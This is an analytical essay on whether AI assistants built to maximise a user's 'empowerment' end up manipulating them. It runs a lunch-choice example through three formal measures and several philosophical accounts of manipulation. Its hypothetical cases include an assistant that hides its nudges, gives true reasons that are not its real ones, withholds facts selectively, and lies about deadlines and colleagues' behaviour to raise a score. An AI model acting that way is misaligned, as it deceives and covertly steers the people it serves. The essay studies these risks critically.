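# Whether an AI assistant that nudges people to widen their options is manipulating them

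## What an option-widening nudge is and what makes it suspect

Most AI assistants guess what a person wants and then help bring it about. For about a decade, a smaller line of research has explored assistants that don't guess the person's goals and instead try to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is roughly the range of outcomes that the person's own actions can bring about. An *empowerment-motivated assistant* clears obstacles and keeps choices open, and the person decides what to do with them. However, someone who always does the same thing or lacks a skill can have less empowerment than someone who explores and learns, so the assistant may have reason to try to change the person's habits as well as their surroundings. Some of these nudges look like good teaching, and others look like manipulation.

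### Helping without guessing the goal

The usual way to build an assistant is to have it infer a person's goal from their behaviour and act to serve that goal. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), researchers at UC Berkeley and Princeton describe several problems with this approach. People may act badly by their own standards, not know their goals, or change them, and an assistant that pursues the wrong goal can do real damage.

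*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the failure with a robot that operates four doors. The person is heading for door C, but the robot guesses B. A robot that attended to empowerment would open both B and C. It would not open A or D, because neither gives the person anywhere new to go. A is too small for the person, and D leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues then tested the idea in a small simulated grid. Four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person who was trying to reach a square unknown to the assistant, and only the assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant tried to guess the goal from among all the squares, the person reached it in 50% of the 100 trials. Often the assistant had put a block on the goal. When the assistant instead raised the person's empowerment, the person reached the goal every time, in 4.8 steps on average. A goal-guessing assistant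 with only two candidates, one of them correct, also succeeded every time, and the person needed 2.57 steps. Guessing is therefore better when the possible goals are few and the list is right, as Du and colleagues concede. They also report that, in a study of real people steering a simulated lunar lander, an assistant using a rough stand-in for empowerment raised the rate of successful landings.

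An earlier argument for the design came from robot safety. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) wanted a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws (do no harm, obey, preserve yourself) that did not require a robot to understand a word like "harm", which lawyers still argue over. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's way. The robot, which the laser cannot hurt, raises the person's empowerment most by standing in the beam so that the person can walk past. It does this without being told where the person is going. Salge and Polani stress that the measure concerns potential actions, not actual ones, so an agent can value a position from which it could jump off a cliff and still never jump. They did not offer this as a complete ethics, and they acknowledged that a measure that looks only a few steps ahead will miss the benefit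 of laws that restrict freedom now to prevent damage later, as laws often do.

The Berkeley and Princeton team compare their assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make decisions that matter instead of prescribing the best outcome. Parents also influence children's behavior directly, with routines, encouragement and the occasional trick to get them to eat vegetables. Most people accept this for children, but an adult who has asked for help with lunch is in a different position.

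### How the person gets into the measure

Doors, blocks and lasers are all outside the person. Whether the assistant also gains by changing the person depends on which of at least three measures its designers chose.

*Empowerment* in the strict sense is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry into future states of the world. It depends on what a person could do, so a habit doesn't change it. A new skill can raise it by making new outcomes possible.

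*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses *effective empowerment*, which is the information that a person's actions carry when the person behaves as they actually do. The choice is partly one of convenience, because a system can observe a person's actual behaviour but not the best possible behaviour. As a result, a person who acts out of habit can score low even when every option is open to them.

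The third measure, *goal-attainment power*, comes from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). It measures how reliably a person could reach each of many possible goals if they pursued it, given a model of how people with limited attention and rationality behave. The result depends on the person's skills, confusion, and beliefs about what other people will do. Heitzig and Potham expect an AI system with this objective to provide useful information and teach people skills. They say it might also strategically manipulate beliefs, giving people inaccurate beliefs about one another where accurate ones would lead to a bad outcome. They leave open whether that would be undesirable, since it would happen only where it raised human power overall, but a person manipulated this way might not find that reason sufficient.

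### Between persuasion and coercion

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the word *nudge* for a change in how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour in a predictable way without removing options or greatly changing their costs. A nudge must also be easy to avoid. In the stock example, from *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz imagine a director of school food services who finds that children eat more of the food at eye level or at either end of the line than of the food in the middle. Putting the fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning the crisps isn't, because it removes an option.

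An *option-widening nudge* is any influence, short of force or threat, meant to make a person explore more, stay flexible or gain skills. Some of these, such as a course of lessons, are not nudges in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. An option-widening nudge steers a person who is content with one thing toward variety, much as the cafeteria director steers people toward fruit. It looks more respectful than the director's nudge because it doesn't seem to favor any particular choice.

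Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. Without using force, he can still nag, exaggerate, sulk, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgment. Ordinary speakers would call most of this manipulation. A medical case, which the encyclopedia takes from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, shows the middle ground more exactly. A physician can convince a patient to take a necessary drug or force the patient to take it. The physician can also show that a refusal would be upsetting, so that the patient, unconvinced but intimidated, takes the drug to keep the peace.

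Not everything in that middle ground is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify, but hardly anyone would accuse them of manipulating the panel. Deciding what counts as manipulation therefore requires a test. Some proposed tests are based on whether the influence is hidden, others on whether it damages reasoning, and others on whether it involves trickery or pressure.

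The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question, whether an influence is manipulation, from the evaluation question, whether it is wrong and why. The two are easy to confuse because "manipulative" already sounds like a criticism, and the answer to one limits the answer to the other. If someone defines manipulation as every influence other than persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong, then people may influence each other only by argument, or by coercion if that is sometimes allowed. Few people would accept this, so either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always wrong must be revised.

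### Ines and her lunch

Each day, an assistant on Ines's phone lists the four lunch places within reach, and she picks one. She goes to the same place 85% of the time. The assistant's objective is to raise her empowerment on one of the three measures, and it could do any of the following.

A. It silently moves her usual place down the list.

B. It keeps a "streak" for trying different places and sends messages that make her feel stuck in a rut.

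C. It suggests a new place, gives its reason for the suggestion and offers a switch that turns such suggestions off.

D. It teaches her to cook, with her agreement.

E. It tells her that a fifth place has opened.

All five can widen her options in at least one of the senses above. D and E make new lunches available to her. A and B don't, but if they work, she will spread her choices more widely, which raises her effective empowerment. C may do a little of both.

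Most people will want to condemn B and accept E, and will hesitate over A. Those reactions may well be right, but the measure doesn't support them. If A and C leave Ines with exactly the same new pattern of lunches, her effective empowerment has risen by the same amount in both cases, even though one of the two influenced her without her knowledge.

Honest help, like manipulation, can change what a person wants. E gives Ines one true fact, yet she may go to the fifth place, like it, and want something different for lunch from then on. If the lessons in D work, she may have less patience for the food she used to order. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post on AI alignment, argues that a person's goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that it is very hard to find a principled line between changing them in a good way, by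 counsel or information, and changing them in a bad one. The post presents this as an obstacle for any AI system meant to empower people, so it applies to Ines's assistant.

Defenders of nudges can argue that the influence in case A is unavoidable. Some place has to be at the top of the list, just as some dish has to be at eye level and a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. If people will be influenced anyway, they argue, there is nothing objectionable about choosing the influence deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car, where he can't help bumping into people. He uses the crowding as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse this bump. The example defeats the argument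 from unavoidability, but it does not show that the assistant did anything wrong, because Jones meant to harm his rival and the reordered list may do Ines good.

E is true, but that alone doesn't clear it of suspicion, because choosing which facts to pass on also steers people. Nutrition labels, the encyclopedia's example, may lead shoppers to choose by health rather than taste. If an assistant tells Ines about every new place that opens but never mentions that her usual place has improved its menu, it pushes her in one direction even though everything it says is true.

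The design is attractive because the assistant forms no view of Ines's goals, but this also creates a further difficulty. Ines may go to the same place because she loves the soup, because a friend eats there, or because she has never thought about it. A push might help her in the last case, but in the others it could weaken something she values. The assistant cannot tell these cases apart, and effective empowerment comes out at the same 85% in all of them. Heitzig and Potham mention a middle course, in which the system starts out ignorant and gradually learns which goals a person really has. That would help Ines, but it would bring back some of the guessing that the design was supposed to avoid.

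An assistant can make the same five moves when the stakes are higher than lunch. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect people to consult assistants about long-term plans and life goals, which would let the assistants influence who their users want to become. They add that the qualities that make an assistant useful, such as fluent conversation and close personalisation, also leave people vulnerable to inappropriate influence. If the list contained job openings instead of restaurants, the assistant in case A would quietly bury the career a person was about to choose.

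### The order of judgment

Anyone assessing one of these pushes should first identify which measure the assistant's objective is to raise, then check whether changing Ines raises it. If it doesn't, the objective gave the assistant no reason to push her, and the push has some other explanation.

The judge then asks whether Ines knew about the push or could easily have found out, whether it bypassed or impaired her capacity to respond to reasons, and whether it played on a vulnerability or led her into a mistake. These questions come from rival accounts of manipulation, so a push can pass one and fail another, and the judge should record each answer separately. The judge next considers intention, because an assistant may manipulate without intending to, or may be incapable of intending anything. It also helps to compare the push with what a teacher or an honest informant would have done for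 Ines.

The judge should decide whether the push was manipulation before weighing what Ines gained from it. Someone who looks at the gain first will be tempted to call the push something kinder, and will end up judging whether it was good instead of whether it was manipulation. The last step is to test the assistant's behavior against a baseline of what Ines would have done, believed or wanted without its influence, and to change the assistant's objective if the test goes badly.

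## How an empowerment objective gives an assistant reason to change behaviour

To judge a push from the assistant, we first need to know whether its score goes up when Ines changes her behaviour. That depends on which of three formulas the designers chose, because the formulas give different answers for the same person and the same lunch. All three give scores in bits, which makes them look more alike than they are.

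The calculation uses a simplified version of Ines, who chooses one of four lunch places each day. Each choice leads to its own outcome, lunch at that place. She skips her usual place on 15% of days, going to each of the other three on 5% of days.

### What she could do

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 by borrowing a quantity from communication engineering. Engineers rate a telephone line by its capacity, the most information that anyone could send down it, whatever people happen to say on the line. For empowerment, the person's actions are the input and the later state of the world is the output:

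empowerment = the maximum, over all possible p(a), of I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later state, and p(a) is the probability that the person picks action a. The mutual information I(A; S) is how much an observer learns about the state, on average, from knowing the action. The maximum is the largest value of I(A; S), in bits, over all possible choices of p(a).

Ines's choice fully determines her lunch, so the mutual information is the unpredictability of her choice, −Σ p log₂ p. It is greatest when she goes to each place a quarter of the time, and then it equals log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The even split is a way to score her situation, not a prediction of what she will choose, so she would still have 2 bits if she ate the same soup every day.

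A fifth place raises her empowerment to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, even if she never goes there. Learning to cook does the same if lunch at home counts as a fifth outcome. So an assistant with this objective has a reason to teach her to cook (case D), or to tell her about the new place (case E) if she has to know about it to go there. The objective gives it no reason to reorder her list or start a streak.

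Over many days, the objective can give the assistant a reason to change what Ines does. If she has to enrol in a cooking class by Friday, what she does this week affects what she could do next month, so the assistant gains by getting her to enrol. In case D she agreed to the lessons, but the formula has no term for agreement. A class she chose freely and one she joined because the assistant made her feel guilty add the same 0.32 bits.

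### What she actually does

Effective empowerment leaves out the maximum and uses the person's actual behaviour. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the assistant's objective adds it up over time:

effective empowerment = the expected value of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ)

Sₜ is the situation at time t, and S⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

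The calculation for a single lunch uses Ines's real frequencies. Her usual place contributes 0.85 × 0.23 bits and the other three contribute 0.05 × 4.32 bits each, for a total of 0.85 bits. (The match with her 85% is a coincidence.) If she chose evenly among the four, the total would be 2 bits. If she went to her usual place 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, it would be 1.36 bits. An unused fifth place adds nothing because its probability is zero.

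The incentives are therefore almost the reverse of those that capacity creates. The assistant gains from cases A, B and C if they work, and it gains from telling her about the fifth place only if she goes there.

The score is highest when Ines's choice has nothing to do with what she likes. If she knew exactly what she wanted and went to the same place every day, her effective empowerment would be 0 bits. If she rolled a four-sided die to choose, it would be 2. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the general point that pursuing a goal rationally conflicts with generating the most information, because people who pursue a goal rationally tend to settle on definite choices, while generating the most information requires choosing at random.

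Maximising effective empowerment is convenient because the assistant can work from observed behaviour, and there is also a proof that connects it to people's interests. The proof assumes that a person picks better actions more often than worse ones, that any state of the world can eventually be reached, and that the person's goals are equally likely to lie anywhere among those states. Under these assumptions, when the assistant looks far enough ahead, effective empowerment sets a lower limit on how well the person does on average, so raising it raises that limit.

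The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption about goals. The assistant is assumed to meet many people who between them want every conceivable thing, and the guarantee is an average over all of them. Nothing in the proof protects Ines, who wants soup, from an assistant that makes her lunches more varied and worse. The Berkeley and Princeton researchers give the more serious example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of holiday, but the researchers do not want an assistant to get in the way of that decision.

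### What she would get if she wanted it

Heitzig and Potham object to capacity because it has no clear connection with attaining goals. They begin with a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal g they take C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it, marked down for delay. Then

goal-attainment power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1, because they want reliable options to count for more than chancy ones. With ζ = 1, four places that Ines would reach half the time would count the same as two that she would always reach. With ζ = 2, the two certain places give 1 bit and the four uncertain ones give 0.

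The paper recommends ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. If Ines can choose any of four places for lunch, she has 2 bits. If a lottery picks the place and she has no say, each place has a one in four chance, and ζ = 2 gives her exactly −2 bits. This argument rests more on neatness than on anything about people, and the paper leaves ζ adjustable.

Suppose now that Ines would get to either of the first two places on 90% of the days when she wanted to. The other two take orders only until eleven, which she forgets half the time, and then she ends up at her usual place. Her success chances are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, their squares add up to 2.12, and her power is 1.08 bits. If the assistant raises one of the 0.5s to 0.9, the sum becomes 2.68 and her power becomes 1.42 bits.

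The assistant could do this by showing Ines how to schedule an order the evening before. It could also tell her, falsely, that the kitchen stops taking orders at ten, so that she always orders in time. Either way she gains 0.34 bits. This follows from one of the axioms Heitzig and Potham use to derive the formula. Under that axiom, which they call consequentialism, C may depend only on how probable the possible courses of events are. This doesn't settle whether indifference to the method is itself manipulative. Another axiom makes the score neutral between goals, so Ines would gain the same 0.34 bits even if she hated the food there.

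If Ines discovers the lie and stops trusting the assistant's true advice, her chances of reaching other places may fall. An assistant that looks far ahead with a good model of her would take this into account, but only as lost lunch options, and it would count nothing against a lie she never discovered.

Goal-attainment power also treats habits differently from effective empowerment. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham sketch a person who sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses deliberately but imperfectly. Ines's habit of going to the soup place lowers her score if it takes her there even when she wants noodles, but not if she would drop it whenever she wanted noodles. That distinction seems right, and effective empowerment cannot make it because it depends only on where she went.

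The table puts the cases side by side, with all figures in bits.

| | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines as she is | 2.00 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| She starts choosing evenly | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.08 |
| A fifth place opens and she never goes | 2.32 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| She becomes reliable at reaching one more place | 2.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

The 1.55 figure is based on the assumptions that she would reach the fifth place 90% of the time if she wanted to, and that having it on the list does not distract her from the others. Only effective empowerment rewards breaking the habit in itself.

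### When the assistant gains by changing her

The assistant has a reason to change Ines only if she would score higher after the change, the assistant plans with a model in which her behaviour depends on its earlier actions, and it gives some weight to later days.

Suppose that one message on Monday would make her choose evenly from Tuesday onwards. If the assistant's model has her going to the usual place 85% of the time whatever it sends, the message is worth nothing to it. If the model lets the message work, effective empowerment is 1.15 bits higher on every later day. With γ = 0.9, each day counts nine-tenths as much as the day before, and the gain from Tuesday on comes to about 10.4 bits. With γ = 0, only Monday counts and the gain is zero again. (In the models discussed here the person and the assistant generally act at the same moment, so a message can affect only later choices.)

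Heitzig and Potham's model includes this dependence. It describes how people adapt to what the AI system has done, which they can see. It assumes that they cannot see the system's policy, the general rule by which it acts, and so cannot respond to that. If the system teaches Ines something or lies to her on Monday, that becomes part of the situation in which she chooses on Tuesday. The system also counts power at later times, discounted at its own rate, so both conditions hold.

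In the mathematical appendix of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the person responds, with some errors, to the assistant's policy itself. The training method uses no explicit model of the person. The assistant acts alongside someone, records what happens, estimates effective empowerment from the record and adjusts itself to get more. If the person changes their habits when pushed, the assistant can learn that pushing works, even if no designer thought of it. Whether such an assistant has a reason to shape people therefore depends on whom it trained with and whether they could change, as well as on its objective.

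The published experiments do not settle the matter. The assistant moved blocks in a grid and carried ingredients in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, where its partner was a program that imitated recorded play. The program reacted to the state of the kitchen but had no tastes that an assistant could change over weeks. The researchers list the lack of tests with real people as a limitation.

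One side experiment compared the usual assistant, with γ = 0.9, with a greedy one that had γ = 0 and took whichever step was most empowering at that moment. Unsurprisingly, the greedy assistant did far worse, since clearing a path through blocks takes planning. Designers therefore have a practical reason to choose an assistant that looks ahead, and such an assistant can also take into account the later benefit of changing the person.

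### An assistant that completes habits

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to a language model that helps people write code. They set γ = 0 and trained the model on a fixed text dataset, so neither condition holds. The resulting assistant does something close to the opposite of widening a person's options.

Ellis and colleagues' method, Empower, starts from the idea that a programmer typing predictable text has little effective empowerment at that moment, because words anyone could guess carry little information about where the program is going. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop, so that the person reaches a real decision sooner. The unpredictability of the next word is only an upper limit on the information it can carry, and Ellis and colleagues say their estimate of that unpredictability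 is rough.

The training data came from 4,138 problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, each with one attempted solution. Each solution was cut at a random point, and a language model estimated how probable the actual continuation was. The assistant was trained to produce only the longest stretch of the continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. Another language model wrote the solutions, standing in for the human programmer, and no person gave feedback during training.

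The same procedure can be applied to Ines's choice of lunch place. Ellis and colleagues express the threshold in bits, with a continuation of probability p counting as −log₂ p bits. They used 0.32 bits (a probability of about 80%) in their simulated tests and 4 bits (about 6%) in their study with people. Ines's usual place comes to 0.23 bits, below both thresholds, and each of the other places comes to 4.32 bits, above both. An Empower assistant for lunch would fill in the usual place and never propose any of the others. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment over the coming months, using a model in which Ines can change, would try to get her out of the habit of going there. Either assistant could truthfully be advertised as raising her effective empowerment.

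Ellis and colleagues first tested the coding assistant with a simulated programmer, whose success rate on contest problems was on average 192% higher than with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, with its suggestions cut off at 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

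| | Empower | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The reported p-value for the preference is 0.015, which matches a one-sided test on 14 people out of 18. A two-sided test would give about 0.03, which is still respectable for so small a study. Participants rated Empower's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The differences in acceptance and deletion are statistically stronger. Participants seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted and guessed less.

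The study is of little help with the question about Ines. It measured whether programmers liked the suggestions and kept them, not whether they considered more ways of solving the problem, learned anything, or wrote code differently afterwards. Fifteen minutes with each assistant would have been too short to tell, and all the tasks were contest problems. The study also isn't evidence that empowerment objectives do not lead to manipulation, because this assistant had no incentive to change anybody. It could still change people by accident. A programmer who never writes the routine parts may get out of practice, and nothing in the training discourages that.

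### Proofs and guesses about the goal-attainment objective

Heitzig and Potham make many predictions about how a system with their objective would behave. They prove some for small, artificial situations and offer the rest as hypotheses. They have not yet tested any of them on people, and they ask independent researchers to try to break the approach.

The proved result closest to Ines's case concerns the length of a menu. Suppose that a person wants one of k options and picks it imperfectly. The wanted option has weight e^β and every other option has weight 1, so the chance of getting the right one is e^β / (e^β + k − 1). The number β measures how well the person chooses. At β = 0 the choice is random, and with a large β it is nearly always right. A longer menu adds goals to the sum but lowers the chance of reaching each one. Setting the two effects against each other gives the best length:

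k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Suppose Ines has e^β = 5 (β is about 1.6). With ζ = 2, the formula gives four as the best menu size for her. She then picks the place she wants five times in eight, and her power is 0.64 bits. If a fifth place is added, she picks the one she wants five times in nine, and her power falls to 0.63 bits. An assistant that judged her this easily distracted would have a small reason not to mention the new place, whereas a capacity-maximising assistant would never withhold it.

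Heitzig and Potham present this as an advantage because the system will not overwhelm people, and it is one if the system has judged the person correctly. But the best menu length grows exponentially with β. A person with β = 1 should see two options and a person with β = 3 should see nineteen, so a modest underestimate of Ines's β would hide most of the restaurants in her neighbourhood. Even with a correct estimate, she would not reliably get what she wants from the best menu. With ζ = 2, anyone who chooses fairly well has only a little over a one-half chance of choosing correctly from a menu of the best length.

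The other results are mostly more reassuring. In one model, a person gives orders and makes mistakes 10% of the time, and the system does best by asking for confirmation once before it acts. In another, a single, perfectly rational person is unsure what the system will do. Here the objective favours true beliefs, because a person who knows how the system will react can plan around it. The system therefore does at least as well, and usually better, by committing in advance to a stated course of action.

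An argument in an appendix supports the same conclusion. If β varies with circumstances, and Ines chooses well at ten in the morning but badly when she is hungry and late, the system gains by bringing about the circumstances in which she chooses well. It would therefore send her the list at ten. An assistant that exploited her worst moments to get her to a particular restaurant would do badly on this objective, because it would lower her chances of reaching the others.

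Heitzig and Potham offer only their intuition that the objective would lead an assistant to teach skills. A lesson did take Ines from 1.08 bits to 1.42, but C(g) describes what she would achieve with the assistant there. If the assistant simply placed her order before eleven whenever she asked, her chances would rise by as much or more, and she would learn nothing. Heitzig and Potham concede that discouraging dependence on the system would take further changes to the design. Whether the assistant teaches Ines or does the job for her would depend on which is quicker and more reliable, and for many tasks a capable assistant will be quicker and more reliable doing the job itself.

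They also have no proof that the system would spread false beliefs about other people, but an example shows why it might. Imagine that Ines and her colleagues share an office kitchen. Each would clean up after cooking if she thought the others did, but nobody thinks so, and the kitchen is unusable. The assistant tells each of them that the others have started cleaning. They all start, so the kitchen becomes usable and everyone can cook lunch. The assistant has increased everyone's goal-attainment power by lying to them.

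In both conjectures, the system changes what someone knows or believes because the change makes their goals easier to reach. Anyone who finds it plausible that the objective would lead the system to teach should therefore find the kitchen lie about as plausible. The proof about binding commitments does not rule out the lie, because it covers only one perfectly rational person. The lie needs several people, or one person who is less than rational, like Ines with her eleven o'clock deadline.

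### Influence over things nobody cares about

In the lunch example, capacity gave the assistant no reason to interfere with Ines's habits, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it can go wrong in another way. They imagine a person with four possible goals who acts three times, and an assistant that can set up the environment in either of two ways.

In one arrangement, only the person's actions towards the goals have any effect. The person can reach any of the four goals with certainty at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 distinguishable histories and a capacity of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In the other arrangement, the goals are blocked, but the person has seven switches unrelated to any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 histories and a capacity of 9 bits. An assistant that maximises capacity chooses the second arrangement,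 where the person can't reach any goal.

Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. For Ines, this would be like using an app that lets her rearrange the icons however she likes, but on which no restaurant will take her order.

The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 situations each. They ranked the situations by capacity and by a quantity that rises and falls with goal-attainment power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, even though every outcome counted as a possible goal and so no influence could be wasted on irrelevant things. They show that when people can reliably reach their goals, capacity cannot be very low, but high capacity does not guarantee that people can reach their goals. They do not claim that any of the measures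 they study, including goal-attainment power, is a safe objective by itself.

The same weakness affects effective empowerment, where it can give an assistant a reason to change Ines's behaviour. Suppose her lunch comes in a box of one of eight colours and the designers included the colour in their description of the world. If she picks colours evenly, her choice carries 3 bits, while an even choice among four restaurants carries only 2. An assistant that runs a streak for trying new colours would therefore outscore one that runs a streak for trying new places. It would be pushing her, perhaps quite hard, towards variety that nobody has a reason to want.

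Goal-attainment power avoids this problem only to the extent that its list of goals leaves out the colours. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to belong to at least one goal, and they acknowledge that the list can distort the result if it divides some goals much more finely than others. They consider avoiding the choice of a list by making every state its own goal, but that would include the colours again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a system with this objective can game the choice of its own goals. For someone assessing a real assistant, the list of goals and the list of things that count as part of the world matter as much as the formula, and designers are less likely to publish these lists than the formula.

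## Is the influence hidden?

Ines sees a few restaurants in some order and an occasional message from her assistant. She never sees the formula behind it, or the list of goals and outcomes its designers chose. On the *hidden-influence account*, an influence manipulates her if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

The wording comes from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). The second condition matters because people overlook most of what affects their choices, and someone who missed a notice she could have seen at a glance has little to complain about. The influence must be hard for her to discover even if she tries to work out why she chose as she did.

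*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one story, friends who don't want to drink alone tempt this person by showing them the finest martinis. In the other, friends who know that the person worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person, unaware of the plan, stays sober. The paper counts only the friends who posted the articles as manipulators, although they wanted what the person also thought best. In the first story, the person can see what the friends are doing and weigh their wishes, so the decision remains the person's own. On this account, an option-widening nudge can be kind and factual and still be manipulation if it is hidden.

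### What has to be hidden

The political theorist Alan Ware proposed in 1981, as one condition among several for manipulation, that the target must either not know about the influence or not understand how it affects their choices. That condition is easily met, since a shopper can see that the fruit is at eye level without understanding how that affects what they buy. Alan Strudler's 2005 version is narrower. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a manipulator changes what someone does by a process that works only as long as that person doesn't know about it. He offered this as enough for manipulation, without claiming that it covers every case. His condition can be tested by telling Ines about the push and seeing whether it still works.

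Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield (2020) holds that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. On either account, the assistant could manipulate Ines even if she read every message, provided she was wrong about what the messages were for. A test for hidden intentions suits an assistant better than a test of what she notices, because most of what an assistant does appears on the screen.

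Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say how much has to be out in the open. Susser and colleagues think that a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packs doesn't have to explain the psychology that makes them effective. Smokers can work out roughly why the pictures are there and how they work, and people make most decisions using reliable assumptions of this kind. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, Susser and colleagues say that the public would rightly feel manipulated, even though every smoker would have seen the pictures.

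They add that the hiding must be intentional. Whether software can intend to hide anything is a separate, difficult question, so the verdicts below concern only what Ines could find out.

### Three questions about each push

A judge can ask three questions about these versions. Could Ines notice the change? Could she find out what it was for? If it was meant to vary her behaviour in general, could she find that out, or would she go on thinking the assistant was looking for a better lunch? "Could" should mean with modest effort, such as tapping the screen or asking the assistant a plain question. A paragraph deep in the terms of service shouldn't count.

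The answers in the table assume an assistant that maximises effective empowerment, which rises when she spreads her choices more evenly.

| | Could she notice it? | Could she find out what it was for? | Could she find out that variety was the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reordered list | Perhaps | No | No |
| B. Streak and "rut" messages | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| C. Suggestion with a reason and an off switch | Yes | Only if the reason is the real one | Only if the assistant says so |
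| D. Cooking lessons she agreed to | Yes | Yes | Easy to guess |
| E. News of a fifth place | Yes | For one announcement, yes | Not if the news is selective |

In case A, Ines might notice that the soup place has dropped to fourth. But lists on phones often change order, and she would probably assume that the order reflects distance or her own past choices. The assistant benefits from that assumption. Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria nudge "plausibly manipulative" because it is meant to work outside people's awareness and uses a bias in how they choose. The phone is worse in one respect, because the assistant reorders the list for Ines alone and she has no other list to compare it with, whereas the cafeteria director sets out one counter for everybody. *Online Manipulation* treats this kind of targeting as making a hidden influence more worrying, though an untargeted one can still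 be manipulative.

If Ines scrolls down and orders the soup without a thought, the push has failed, and on this account the assistant has not manipulated her. It has still engaged in what Susser and colleagues call a manipulative practice, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This idea is more useful for judging an assistant because it doesn't require knowing what went on in Ines's head. They also hold that manipulation interferes with how a person decides, whatever the person ends up doing. Comparing where Ines ate with where she would have eaten anyway could therefore miss some manipulation.

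The influence in Case B is less hidden than one might expect, since the streak openly rewards trying new places. The messages are less clear. Ines may take "Same again?" for a friendly remark, when the assistant chose those words because they make people feel stale. Similarly, Uber has told drivers who tried to log off that they were a few dollars short of some arbitrary total. A driver can read that message without realising that the total means nothing, which meets Ware's condition. On the two-condition version, though, the influence isn't hidden from a driver who could easily have worked that out.

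C is more polite than B, but it can conceal more. Suppose the message recommends a Korean place, saying that Ines likes spicy food and that the queue is short, and both statements are true. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment gains when she goes somewhere she seldom goes, regardless of the spice or the queue, so it would have no reason to recommend her usual place even if the best spicy lunch in the neighbourhood were there. The message gives her good reasons to go, but they aren't why the assistant sent it. Her position is much like that of the smoker in the story about the alcohol lobby, although nobody here wants to harm her. The off switch helps less than it seems to, because she will decide whether to use it believing that she is getting tips about food.

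A judge can check the stated reason by asking what the assistant would have done if the facts had been different. The reason didn't drive the recommendation if the assistant would have recommended the Korean place despite a long queue, giving another reason, and would not have switched to the usual place even if it had fitted the stated reason better. An honest message might say that Ines has eaten at the same place most days this month, that the assistant suggests others to get her to vary where she eats, and that it doesn't know whether she will like this one better. That message is less enticing, and an assistant that learns from which messages work may well learn to stop sending it.

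Little is hidden in case D, since anyone who agrees to cooking lessons knows they will make it possible to cook lunch. The same is true of a single announcement in case E. But if the assistant leaves out improvements at Ines's usual place, she would find it nearly impossible to notice the omission. Minnesota once truthfully told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping the rest would follow. Susser and colleagues think this was plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state put it, because its purpose may have been hidden. They don't have this worry about nutrition labels, since shoppers understand why the labels are there.

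### Open pressure and unnoticed kindness

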